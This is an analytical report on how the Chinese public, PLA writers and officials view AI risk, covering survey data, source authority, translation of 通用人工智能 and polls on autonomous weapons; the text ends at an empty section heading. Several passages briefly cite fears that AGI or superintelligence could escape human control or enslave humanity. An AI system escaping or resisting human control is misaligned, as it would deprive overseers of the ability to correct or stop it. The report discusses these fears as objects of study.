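# How the Chinese public and defence community see catastrophic and military AI risk

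## The people, institutions and sources behind Chinese views of AI danger

People and institutions in China hold views about many harms that artificial intelligence (AI) may do. These range from everyday problems, such as voice-cloning fraud and job loss, to catastrophic AI risk, meaning mass death or lasting damage to humanity through misuse, accident, war or loss of human control. These views matter outside China because China and the United States lead the world in AI and are both building it into their armed forces. An agreement to keep AI away from nuclear weapons would need Chinese officials who think the danger is real.

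Chinese views of AI danger come from four groups. Members of the general public encounter AI at work and on their phones, and outsiders know their opinions mostly through surveys. The Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs write the laws and negotiate abroad. Military and strategic writers are officers, researchers at military academies, defence engineers and university specialists who publish on future war. Military enthusiasts (军迷) are civilians with no official role who follow and argue about weapons online, including military AI, for pleasure.

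### The army, its commission and the internet regulator

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The commission has had seven seats since 2017. Only two were filled in August 2026, by Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field, according to *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026). In January the defence ministry had announced investigations of the last two members with substantial operational experience. In late October party leaders promoted Zhang to the Politburo, the party's top governing body, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Officers who publish on AI in 2026 have seen their superiors disappear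 from their posts, which may affect what they write.

The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet, including online content and data. It serves as the office of a party commission that Xi also chairs. It led the drafting of China's 2023 rules on generative AI (the kind that produces text and images), which cover services for the public but not weapons. On military questions, the agency matters mainly as a censor, because it limits what platforms may carry.

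### From mechanized to intelligentized war

PLA planners describe modernization as three overlapping phases. Mechanization (机械化) means engines and armour. Informatization (信息化) adds information technology, which links commanders to their units, guides precision strikes and opens space and cyberspace to military use. Intelligentization (智能化) adds AI, and intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is war in which AI shapes sensing, command and weapons.

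The PLA's phases of modernization overlap. According to Bresnick (2024) in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Xi told the 2017 party congress that the PLA should achieve basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and in the same speech told it to speed up intelligentization. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called AI a rare opportunity to "overtake on the curve", a metaphor from racing. The national plan for 2026–30 reinforces the shift to intelligentized warfare, according to Nishanth P (2026) in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*. Yet the PLA has released no official guidance on how it plans to fight such a war, and Bresnick thinks the definitions are deliberately vague.

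Under this scheme, AI is the next stage of military history, so a PLA author can ask how to adopt it safely but can hardly ask whether to adopt it. In January 2025, *PLA Daily* (解放军报), the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, in which Rong and Hu (2025) asked whether humans could control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most tasks. In an editor's afterword on the same page, Ye Chaoyang wrote that nobody can halt technological development and that whoever sees its direction clearly will be better placed to win.

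### What there is to fear

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a working system to cause harm, for example by making the deepfakes Rong and Hu describe, which falsify the state of a battlefield. Technical failure happens without anyone intending harm, as when skewed data or faulty code causes a weapon to hit civilians or its own side. Escalation means that AI makes a war more likely to start or grow, which can happen even when the systems work exactly as designed. Rong and Hu argue that if AI favours the attacker strongly enough, striking first becomes the best defence, and both sides then have cause to fear a crisis. Loss of control (失控) means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

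Chinese authors do not always separate catastrophic risks from more ordinary ones. In *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, Metcalf (2022) translates a 2019 list of ethical problems from specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They worried that commercial AI might leak soldiers' personal data and that nobody would be held accountable for a mistaken strike on civilians. They also listed the danger that a superintelligence might evolve by itself and enslave humanity. An analyst could accurately quote the list as proof that the PLA fears extinction or that it fears data leaks.

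"Control" has different meanings in this literature. Western safety researchers usually mean a human's ability to stop the machine. The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, and Metcalf argues that its writers' constant emphasis on control fits the Party's demand for absolute authority over its weapons as well as its soldiers. A PLA text about uncontrollable systems may therefore be more about obedience than catastrophe. Chinese speakers also use 失控 ("out of control") for a skidding car or a crisis that gets out of hand, so the word alone is little evidence of what a writer means.

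Much of the military debate concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Writers in China, as elsewhere, use three phrases to describe the human's role. A human in the loop approves each action, a human on the loop supervises and can intervene, and a human out of the loop takes no part once the system is running.

### Which sources carry authority

Foreign readers have often wrongly treated every Chinese military text as policy. In *Observations on PLA Studies*, Mattis warns against inferring capabilities, doctrine or intentions from PLA publications without asking how authoritative each one is. War on the Rocks' *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* contrasts *Unrestricted Warfare*, which two colonels wrote as individuals thinking about the future, with *Science of Military Strategy*, which 35 researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote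 and coordinated with the relevant PLA departments. Only the second book is good evidence of the PLA's settled views.

Leaders' speeches, party decisions and regulations rank highest, because officials below have to act on them. In April 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, the first since 2018, where he mentioned AI risks and called for new laws and risk monitoring. *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the state news agency's account in English. Five-Year Plans rank equally high. They steer budgets and regulators for years, as *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) explains, but their language is general. The only concrete AI harms in the plan for 2026–30 are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

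Texts of this rank show the line that officials must follow, but they are poor evidence of what anyone does about it. On military AI, CSET researchers note that high-level plans indicate little about development in practice, and that sceptics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk". Chang points out in a guest post on Chinese military strategy that defence white papers are not legally binding and do not direct the PLA's force planning.

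*PLA Daily* publishes nothing without institutional authorization. Lim, who counted the paper's themes over more than eight years, sensibly concludes that it can show what the institution has repeatedly endorsed but not what individual officers privately believe. An opinion that appears year after year is much closer to an institutional position than one that appears once, which proves only that the editors allowed it. In 2021, for example, the editors ran two columnists side by side on whether unmanned systems would take the leading role in future wars. One expected machines to do nearly all the fighting, and the other insisted that humans must hold the right to fire. Metcalf takes the pairing as a sign that the PLA was still debating the question.

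Military journals carry less authority but more detail. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Twenty came from PLA affiliates, 16 from people in the defence industry and 12 from academics at civilian universities. Bresnick thinks these authors are unlikely to misdescribe the technology deliberately, because they write for one another. That seems right, though an honest author can still be out of date or lack permission to publish what he knows. The journals can show which problems specialists think worth arguing about, but not whether commanders agree, and Bresnick makes no claim about the authors' influence. Mattis adds that PLA texts often blur the capabilities the army has with those it wants. The same cautions apply to more recent work such as *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial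 Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers.

University scholars have less access to secret information. They can show how informed civilians think about a danger and which foreign arguments have reached them, but they cannot make commitments on the army's behalf. Foreigners meet them at conferences and unofficial dialogues, and can easily mistake their views for representative ones because these scholars are the easiest to reach.

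Commercial media can show which views circulate, but not what an independent press thinks. Sina Military, the defence channel of a commercial news portal, carried Rong and Hu's article, as did the PLA's website and two state outlets, so the four copies represent only one opinion.

Social media posts have no authority, but they are the best place to see how enthusiasts talk when nobody has commissioned them to, and which jokes, fears and boasts catch on. They cannot show how many people agree, because the loudest users post most and censors remove an unknown share of posts. Mei Danowski notes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the new Five-Year Plan, that the state's "Qinglang" (Clean and Bright) campaigns have targeted misinformation and other unwelcome content since 2016. This ranking of sources by authority leaves out surveys, because their value depends on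 sampling and on whether respondents censor themselves.

The highest-ranking source is not necessarily the most truthful. A Politburo statement binds officials but reveals almost nothing of the argument behind it, while an obscure journal article may describe a real weakness even though it binds nobody.

### Worries in borrowed voices

When PLA authors do describe a weakness, they are often indirect. Metcalf gives the example of who is accountable when an autonomous weapon kills. A PLA researcher will summarize Western scholars who worry about this rather than write that the army should worry about it, because recommending policy is the party's prerogative. Colleagues who read the summary still know that somebody thought the subject worth attention.

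Metcalf applies this method to a 2021 article by Zhang and Yang, scientists at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The PLA funded the research, and the article cites only publications from outside China. Zhang and Yang set out three dilemmas of lethal autonomous weapons: whether an algorithm can tell targets apart, how to weigh military need against collateral damage, and who is responsible when no human decides to kill. They then conclude in their own voice that the best current system combines humans and machines. Metcalf treats the article as a clue to the PLA's research priorities, and he connects its conclusion to the party's wish to keep the army under direct control.

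The inference is plausible but uncertain. A Chinese scientist might cite only foreign work because much of the literature on autonomous weapons is in English. Metcalf himself says that reading between the lines requires several sources. The funding and the closing recommendation are stronger evidence here than the list of references.

Rong and Hu use the same device for a more serious subject. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that he has never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one. Then they ask whether humans could control a powerful AGI, call the question worthy of deep reflection, and leave it unanswered. Bresnick also allows for disguised criticism. Because openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career, he counts an author's recommendation that China develop a technology as evidence that the PLA lacks it. The rule is reasonable,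 but it will sometimes lead him to misread ordinary advice as criticism.

### What silence can mean

If authors hint at what they may not say, a subject missing from their writing might be too dangerous even to hint at, or nobody might have thought of it. *PLA Daily* authors often write about the quality of the data that military AI needs and about officers who falsify reports, but Lim found no article arguing that purges frighten officers into false reporting, which then corrupts the data. Perhaps nobody can print that argument in Xi's own military newspaper, in which case its absence is not evidence of what officers privately understand. The institution may also not have recognised the problem. Lim concludes that open sources cannot settle which explanation is true.

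Omissions can also have more ordinary explanations. Metcalf noticed that none of his PLA sources on AI ethics discussed the party, which is odd in an army that treats ethics as a branch of politics. He suggests that the party's role may have been too obvious to mention. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the April 2025 Politburo session, Helen Toner of CSET observed that the official account did not mention AGI, superintelligence or large language models. She took the text as largely a continuation of earlier party messaging. Official summaries of Politburo meetings are short and abstract by design, so the omission is weak evidence about what the members discussed.

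Bresnick warns that state censors could also skew any collection of articles by removing entire publications. Views that writers censor themselves never reach print at all. Counting articles cannot correct for either problem, so finding a worry in print is better evidence that people hold it than not finding it is evidence that they don't.

### The two meanings of 通用人工智能

Statements about 通用人工智能 can mislead in translation because the term has two meanings that Chinese grammar does not distinguish. 人工智能 is artificial intelligence, and 通用 means general or for general use. The full term can mean artificial general intelligence, a machine that equals people across most tasks, or general-purpose AI, a system with many uses.

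China's plan for 2026–30 contains the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径, which two contributors to DigiChina's collection translate differently. Johanna Costigan renders it as exploring development pathways toward "general-purpose AI", which would mean the state is encouraging versatile software. Paul Triolo renders it as exploring the development of "artificial general intelligence", which would mean the state is taking a cautious first step toward a human-level machine. Much of the dispute over whether China is pursuing AGI depends on which translation is used.

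A reader who does not notice the translation choice can badly misread the text. The online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* took the phrase to mean AGI. Its author was amazed that a 140-page document gave less than half a sentence to the most important invention in history, and concluded that the drafters probably did not understand it. A commenter replied that the term had appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose" was the better translation, which makes the half-sentence unremarkable.

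The ambiguity also affects statements about danger. In April 2023 the Politburo called, in one sentence, for attention to developing 通用人工智能 and preventing risks. If the term means AGI, China's leaders were linking human-level AI with danger, which was striking in 2023, but if it means general-purpose AI, they were giving the usual advice to supervise a new industry. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* uses a middle rendering, "general artificial intelligence", and cites a definition from the state-run *Economic Daily* of a system with universality, autonomy, creativity and the ability to learn. This definition describes more than versatile software but does not clearly claim equality with humans.

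Context sometimes shows whether the Chinese term means AGI or general-purpose AI. Rong and Hu's article gives the Chinese term once and then uses the English letters "AGI" throughout, and an editor's note describes intelligence on a par with that of humans, so there is little doubt that they meant human-level AI. Ye Chaoyang's afterword on the same page returns to the Chinese characters, which the English translator rendered as "general-purpose AI".

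## What surveys show about Chinese public views of AI risk

The ambiguity of 通用人工智能 matters little in opinion polls, because the big international surveys cover AI that people already use. Chinese respondents give some of the most positive answers in the world, but these answers show almost nothing about how people view catastrophic risk. Some respondents may also answer positively because they fear falling behind, rather than because they are enthusiastic about AI.

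### Benefits, drawbacks and nerves

The polling company Ipsos has run its AI Monitor survey every year since 2022. In one question, Ipsos asks respondents whether they agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". In 2025, it surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics, reproduces the results.

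Commentators quote different figures for the gap between China and the United States on this item because they use results from different years. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, quote 78% for China and 35% for the United States in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 83% and 39% for 2024. Zilan Qian, in an essay for the magazine Asterisk, gives the 2025 results as more than 85% and less than 45%. Both publics have become more positive about AI, but the gap barely changed between 2022 and 2024, from 43 points to 44.

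Stanford HAI puts the Chinese rise between 2022 and 2025 at nine points, which makes the 2025 figure about 87%. According to a footnote, Ipsos supplied the 2025 Chinese data, which may not appear in its published reports.

A second item asks whether AI products "make me nervous". In 2025, 52% agreed across all the countries surveyed, but fewer than half did in China. China and Indonesia had the highest shares of people who said that AI products excited them. In most North American and European countries, fewer people were excited and more were nervous. People in some countries tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, but this is unlikely to fully explain the Chinese answers, because it would also have raised the share who said they were nervous.

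Chinese respondents also expected practical gains from AI. Some 78% thought it would reduce the time they need to get things done, compared with 56% worldwide. They were more hopeful than most about their own jobs and the job market, while only 33% of Americans expected AI to make their jobs better.

Part of the gap reflects American pessimism. In Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries, 35% of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society, 10% said the effect was positive, and a majority said it was mixed. Americans were also the most likely to expect AI to harm their country's economy. Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* attributes this pessimism to a general distrust of institutions and a belief that the economy favours the rich and powerful, and reports similar attitudes in Canada, Australia and Great Britain. China would look ordinary next to Indonesia, where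 80% saw more benefits than drawbacks in 2024. Attitudes are also changing in Europe. In Germany, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points between 2022 and 2025, more than in China, though from a much lower base.

### Trust and regulation

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with 1,001 to 1,098 respondents in each country. They asked each person "How willing are you to trust AI" about one randomly assigned subject: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. By trust they meant a willingness to rely on a system's output or to give it information, so a person could have high trust in AI and still think that it may one day escape human control.

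The University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), which ran and funded the study, published a separate sheet of Chinese results. In China, 68% of respondents were willing to trust AI, and 92% accepted or approved of it. The 73% that Qian quotes from this study measures trust in AI at work.

| Item and source | China | Comparison | Fieldwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| More benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos, in Stanford HAI) | 83% | US 39%, Netherlands 36%, all countries 55% | 2024 |
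| Same item (Ipsos, in Stanford HAI) | about 87% | US under 45%, all countries 59% | March–April 2025 |
| Willing to trust AI (Gillespie and colleagues) | 68% | Advanced economies 39%, all countries 46% | November 2024–January 2025 |
| AI regulation is needed (same study) | 63% | All countries 70% | same |
| Present laws or safeguards are adequate (same study) | 69% | All countries 43% | same |

In the same sheet, only 10% of Chinese respondents believed that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, but 67% were concerned about negative outcomes and 62% reported inaccurate results from AI. A majority, at least 57%, must therefore have been concerned without believing that the risks outweigh the benefits. Quoting only the 10% or only the 67% would make the Chinese public look more complacent or more frightened than it is.

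Chinese respondents were slightly less likely than people elsewhere to say that AI needs regulation, and far more likely to say that existing safeguards are sufficient (69%). Yet only 49% were aware of any AI rules or policies in their country, so at least a fifth of the sample considered the safeguards sufficient without knowing of any. Their approval seems to reflect confidence in the authorities more than a judgement of the rules. Support for laws and other action against a specific harm, AI-generated misinformation, was almost the same in China (86%) as worldwide (87%).

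In a 2025 Ipsos survey, 31% of people in the United States trusted their government to regulate AI, compared with 39% in Great Britain, 42% in France, 49% in Germany and 81% in Singapore. Stanford HAI gives no figure for China. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that just 27% of people in China trust their government on AI, but that number is the Pew Research Center's median share of people across 25 other countries who trust China to regulate AI effectively.

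Wording can also matter a lot. Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI "effectively", 13 points more than told Ipsos in the same year that they trusted it to do so "responsibly". A gap of that size between two different surveys may mean nothing, but the gap of more than 40 points on benefits comes from one survey with one wording.

### What elite students said about extinction in 2024

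None of the eleven AI Monitor statements that Stanford HAI reproduces mentions extinction, superintelligence, weapons or loss of control. Corvino and Li did ask about the fate of humanity when they surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities, on 18–20 April 2024. Their results are now dated, since the students answered before OpenAI released GPT-4o.

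Corvino and Li recruited respondents through the "Treehole" (树洞) forums, which only current students of each university can enter. They paid each participant a random amount between 3 and 20 yuan (about $0.42 to $2.80) through a WeChat account, which stopped people from answering twice. They also used respondents' stated university and internet address to exclude outsiders. About 60% of respondents were men. Neither university publishes its gender balance, but Corvino and Li estimated a similar split from indirect sources, so they did not reweight the answers.

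| Statement | Agree | Neutral or unsure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| AI will be developed safely without US–China cooperation | 25.7% | 13.6% | 60.7% |
| Large-scale AI development should pause for at least six months | 35.2% | 21% | 43.3% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3% | 19.0% | 63.7% |
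| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 17.5% | 32.6% |

(The article's own summary prints 31% for regulation and 7% for cooperation. Digits have evidently dropped out of both numbers, and the full text has the figures above.)

Half the students expected AI to surpass human intelligence, but only 17% agreed that it could threaten humanity. At least 32% of the sample therefore expected AI to surpass human intelligence and did not agree that it could threaten humanity. When the polling firm YouGov asked Americans a similar question in 2023, 17% thought it very likely that AI would cause human extinction and another 27% thought it somewhat likely. The comparison is rough because the American poll was a year older and sampled adults generally, and because Corvino and Li asked students how *worried* they were but reported the answers as agreement or disagreement.

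Students also ranked possible causes of human extinction, and misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. AI also came last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked US adults a nearly identical question in 2023, so the students' ranking is not good evidence of a particularly Chinese indifference, though people sometimes read it that way. A ranking also doesn't measure how large people think the danger is, since someone could rank AI last and still think it deserves a great deal of attention.

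The students answered differently when all the options were dangers of AI. Surveillance and loss of privacy received the most first-place rankings (26.6%), followed by existential risk. Existential risk fell to third, behind misinformation, when Corvino and Li also counted lower rankings. The two sets of answers are compatible because the students first compared AI with nuclear war, then compared extinction with dangers such as biased algorithms. The prominence of surveillance is notable given how extensively the Chinese state uses it.

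Contrary to the usual pattern, the Chinese students were more worried than US adults about AI's effects on their own daily lives. Among the students, 31% were worried and 49% were not, whereas Rethink Priorities had found that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all.

They were less supportive of a pause than Americans, among whom 51% to 61% supported one, depending on the poll and the wording. An earlier survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing organization run by the researcher Zeng Yi, also found lower support. In its Chinese sample, 27.4% supported a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 5.65% supported a pause on all research on large models. But 90.8% wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance for large models used in social services, so many respondents who did not support a pause still wanted AI to be regulated.

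Corvino and Li take the 60.7% figure to mean that these students think safe AI requires cooperation between the two countries, which is probably right for most of them. The students rejected the claim that AI will be developed safely without cooperation, and a pessimist who expected disaster either way would reject it too. But there cannot have been many such pessimists, since only 7.5% of the sample disagreed that AI would do more good than harm.

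None of these findings generalize to the whole country, as Corvino and Li acknowledge. Students at two elite universities in Beijing are worth studying because some will later run ministries and companies, but they know more about AI than most people and have better prospects in an economy that uses it.

### The last bus

Qian's essay treats Chinese enthusiasm for AI as largely sincere and begins its explanation with the layoffs of the 1990s. In 1997 the Chinese state decided to keep its strategic enterprises and let the rest restructure, merge or collapse, under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency" (减员增效). By the end of 1999, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs. In Tiexi, an industrial district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost theirs. State employers had also provided housing, medical care, childcare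 and pensions, so losing a job disrupted much of a family's life.

In the same years, the Pearl River Delta, next to Hong Kong, was growing fast, with output rising almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. As fortunes quickly diverged, many people concluded that those who had lost out were lazy or unskilled, a view encouraged by official language about self-improvement. Government relief funds were often too small or never arrived, and what did arrive rarely reached the people it was meant for. The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes the resulting outlook as a "last bus" mentality, in which people see every opportunity as the final one and believe that missing it means losing everything.

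In Asterisk, Qian traces this through a series of crazes. Around 2000 the craze was for English, and tens of thousands of people filled stadiums to shout English phrases. In the 2010s it was for coding. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for rudimentary AI courses. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their devices, despite several state warnings about its security.

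A person with this outlook could honestly agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, say they trust it, and use it every day, yet still dread it. Qian points out that nearly all Chinese respondents in the KPMG study accepted the use of AI, but 49% believed it would replace jobs. Questions about AI's benefits also don't specify who receives them. Many Chinese people regard the layoffs of the 1990s as painful for the workers but good for the nation, and they may regard AI the same way. The usual poll questions do not distinguish between these attitudes.

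This is a convincing criticism of the benefits question but a weaker explanation of why China scores so high. Respondents in Indonesia and Thailand give similar answers on benefits, though neither country went through China's layoffs, and Gillespie and colleagues find the same combination of heavy use, high trust and acceptance in India, Nigeria and Egypt. Half of all employees in their 47 countries felt they would be left behind if they did not use AI, so the fear is not peculiar to China either. The cause seems to be something more general about fast-growing economies, with Chinese history perhaps adding to it.

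The excitement item also fits Qian's account poorly. Frightened people may well call a technology beneficial, but they have less reason to say it excites them, and China is near the top on that item too. Still, a question about whether *products* make people nervous would not detect a fear of losing one's place to a neighbour who uses them better. More than 40% of Chinese employees told the Melbourne researchers that AI had increased their workload, stress and pressure, which fits Qian's account quite well.

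A better survey could settle more of this. If Qian is right, people in the north-east who lived through the layoffs should use AI heavily and also worry a lot, and people of the same age in the Pearl River Delta should worry less. The survey could also ask respondents whether they would still use AI if nobody around them did. This would help distinguish enthusiasts, who should say yes, from people who use AI for fear of being left behind and might be relieved to stop.

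### Who answers online surveys

Online panels are made up of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires. Stanford HAI warns, in discussing the Melbourne study, that panel members in poorer countries tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the population. The study's Nigerian sample was noticeably more urban and educated than the country's population. Across all 47 countries, 51% of respondents had been to university.

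The researchers matched their samples to official statistics on age, gender and region, but a 60-year-old villager with a university degree and a smartphone could still be surveyed in place of one with neither. The study also found that people who were younger, richer, university-educated or trained in AI trusted AI more. The sampling would therefore tend to make the Chinese results look too favourable.

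The study found that 89% of Chinese respondents intentionally use AI at least every few months, against 53% of Americans. Stanford HAI notes that population-wide data show the reverse, with more AI use in richer countries. The survey may count occasional users that other data miss, but the more obvious explanation is that its panel consisted of unusually keen internet users.

Gillespie and colleagues reply that the differences between emerging and advanced economies remain after they control for age and education. This makes it unlikely that the gap exists only because the Chinese sample has more graduates. But statistical controls only compare people who answered the survey, so they cannot show what a farmer who has never joined a survey panel thinks. Educated and less educated panel members may also resemble each other more than either group resembles people outside the panel.

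### Censored news and careful answers

Chinese censorship can distort a poll even when everyone answers honestly, because respondents judge AI partly on what they have heard. Qian says that most records of the 1990s layoffs have been censored or left out of official culture, while television dramas celebrate the people who did well. In January 2026 state media remade "New Boy", a hopeful 1999 pop song, as "New Bot", in praise of AI and robots, but the remake did not become a hit. If censors treated news of AI's harms as they have treated the layoffs, even a perfect survey would find more favourable views of AI than people would hold if they knew about those harms.

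They probably do not go that far. King, Pan and Roberts, in a 2013 article that Corvino and Li cite, found that Chinese censors let through much criticism of the government and concentrated on posts that might lead to collective action. If that pattern holds, censors should remove posts that rally workers against automation but leave complaints about a bad chatbot. The authorities also publicize some dangers themselves, as they did with OpenClaw. Censors cannot hide errors that users see on their own screens, and 62% of the Melbourne study's Chinese respondents said they had experienced such errors. People are most likely to be unaware of harm to others, such as layoffs in another city.

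Students may also have censored their answers. Corvino and Li promised them anonymity but needed their WeChat IDs to pay them, which might have made cautious students doubt that promise. They identify the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States as politically sensitive, because the most popular answer to each was also the government's position. The question of whether AI could threaten humanity is less sensitive, since Xi himself has talked about the risks of AI and a student who expressed worry would not obviously be contradicting him.

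Researchers can estimate how many people hide an opinion by means of a list experiment, which lets respondents admit to it without identifying themselves. Suppose that 1,000 people take part and that the researchers randomly split them into two groups of 500. The first group sees three harmless statements:

- I have used a chatbot this month.
- I own a robot vacuum cleaner.
- I have ridden in a driverless taxi.

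One group of respondents sees three statements, and a second group sees the same three and a fourth: "I think the government is pushing AI too fast." Respondents report only how many of the statements are true of them, not which ones, so someone in the second group who answers "two" does not reveal whether the fourth statement is one of them.

Say that the average count is 1.40 in the first group and 1.72 in the second. Chance assigned people to the groups, so the harmless statements should be true equally often in both, and the difference must come from the fourth statement:

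1.72 − 1.40 = 0.32

About 32% of people therefore think the government is pushing AI too fast. If the researchers also ask the first group directly whether they agree with the statement, and only 12% say they do, then around 20% hold the opinion but will not admit it.

The method has a price, which is precision. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error on the difference is

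1.96 × √(0.9²/500 + 0.9²/500) ≈ 0.11

The true figure could therefore be from 21% to 43%, whereas the direct question has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The estimate is also invalid if adding the fourth statement changes how people count the other three. Anyone who answers "four" reveals that the fourth statement is true of them, so researchers choose three harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

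In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Carter, Carter and Schick ran list experiments on a much more sensitive subject, support for the Communist Party. When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents said they supported the party. In the list experiments, support was between 50% and 70%, and the researchers consider even this an upper limit, because a list may not remove all of the fear of answering honestly. Direct questions therefore overstated support by roughly 20 to 40 points.

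### How large the errors would have to be

A rough test of the AI results is to subtract those 20 to 40 points from the 87% who saw more benefits than drawbacks, which leaves 47% to 67%. Even the lower number is just above the American figure. This correction is probably too large, since opinions about AI products are surely less dangerous to express than opinions about the Party.

A similar test works for panel bias. Suppose that only 60% of Chinese adults resemble the people on online panels. If 87% of them agreed and all other adults disagreed, the national figure would still be 52%. The two worst cases together would eliminate the Chinese lead, but only if large numbers of respondents lied about consumer products and everyone unlike the panel members disagreed. The surveys are therefore strong evidence that a larger share of people in China than in the United States think AI brings more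 good than harm, but much weaker evidence that the difference is 40 points or that it reflects enthusiasm.

The finding that 69% thought present safeguards sufficient is much less reliable, because the question comes close to asking whether the authorities are doing their job. A correction of 20 to 40 points would leave 29% to 49%, a range that includes the worldwide figure of 43%, so China may not be unusual here. The students' support for regulation is open to the same objection, but it was hardly distinctive anyway, since a Harris and MITRE poll in late 2022 found 82% of US adults in favour.

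The finding that 67% of Chinese respondents were concerned about negative outcomes is more reliable, and the true share may well be higher, because most of the likely errors would lower the figure. Respondents who hide their worries from pollsters lower it, as does censorship that keeps bad news from the public. A panel with many keen AI users probably lowers it too, although keen users also see more of AI's mistakes.

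The main weakness of the survey's results on extinction is the sample. Self-censorship is a lesser concern, but all the respondents were students at two universities who used a campus forum and were willing to answer for a few yuan. Few of them were frightened, and their answers are decent evidence that in April 2024 a well-informed group of young Chinese people mostly did not expect AI to threaten humanity. The answers are not evidence of what the wider public thought then, and they are a poor guide to what even students at the same universities think now that ordinary people have AI agents on their phones.

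## What the Chinese public thinks of AI in weapons

The surveys of general attitudes did not cover weapons, and the results of polls that did seem to conflict. In 2018 and 2020, most Chinese respondents said they opposed autonomous weapons. In early 2026, Chinese respondents on average approved of all six military uses of AI they were asked to rate, including a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Opinion may have changed between these polls, but differences in the questions probably explain more of the conflict.

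### The Ipsos polls of 2017 to 2020

Ipsos ran its 2018 and 2020 polls for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons. Ipsos first told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of these weapons. It explained that the weapons, unlike present-day drones, would select and attack targets without human intervention, then asked how respondents felt about their use in war.

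In late 2018, 60% of 1,001 Chinese respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 32% supported them, according to Ipsos's *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose…* (2019). Among 1,000 Americans, 52% were opposed and 24% in favour. China had both more opponents and more supporters because only 8% of Chinese respondents were unsure, compared with 24% of Americans. Among people who gave an opinion, opposition was similar, at 65% in China and 68% in the United States.

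Less than two years earlier, in January 2017, 47% of Chinese respondents supported the weapons, a share second only to India's in Ipsos's *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*. Human Rights Watch (2019), which coordinated the campaign, reported that Chinese opposition then rose by 24 percentage points, the largest increase in any country. That implies about 36% were opposed in 2017.

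Human Rights Watch took the worldwide increase, from 56% to 61%, as a sign that public sentiment was hardening. The 24-point rise in China is harder to accept as a real change in opinion. It may be due to the question's wording, which Human Rights Watch says changed slightly in 2018, although Ipsos's *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) says that respondents in all three polls saw the same question. The rise may also reflect differences between the samples polled each time. Ipsos warns that its online samples in China and Turkey, which had the next-largest rise at 21 points, are wealthier and better connected than the population.

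By the end of 2020, opposition had fallen to 53% in China and risen to 55% in the United States, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). In 2018 Ipsos had put the margin of error for a sample of 1,000 at 5 points after weighting. If both Chinese polls had that margin, the margin on the change between them would be

√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 points

which is exactly the size of the fall. It might therefore be noise. On the other hand, Ipsos had raised its upper age limit from 64 to 74, and in the all-country averages older people were more opposed, so the new age range should if anything have pushed Chinese opposition up.

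The 2018 poll also asked opponents to choose their reasons from a list. Among Chinese opponents, 67% said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, close to the 66% worldwide. But 59% worried about technical failures, compared with 45% worldwide. More reliable weapons would address only the technical objection. Respondents could choose several reasons, so it is unknown how many chose both. A third of the Chinese opponents did not choose the moral reason, and their opposition might weaken as the technology improves.

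### An experiment on targeting errors and enemies

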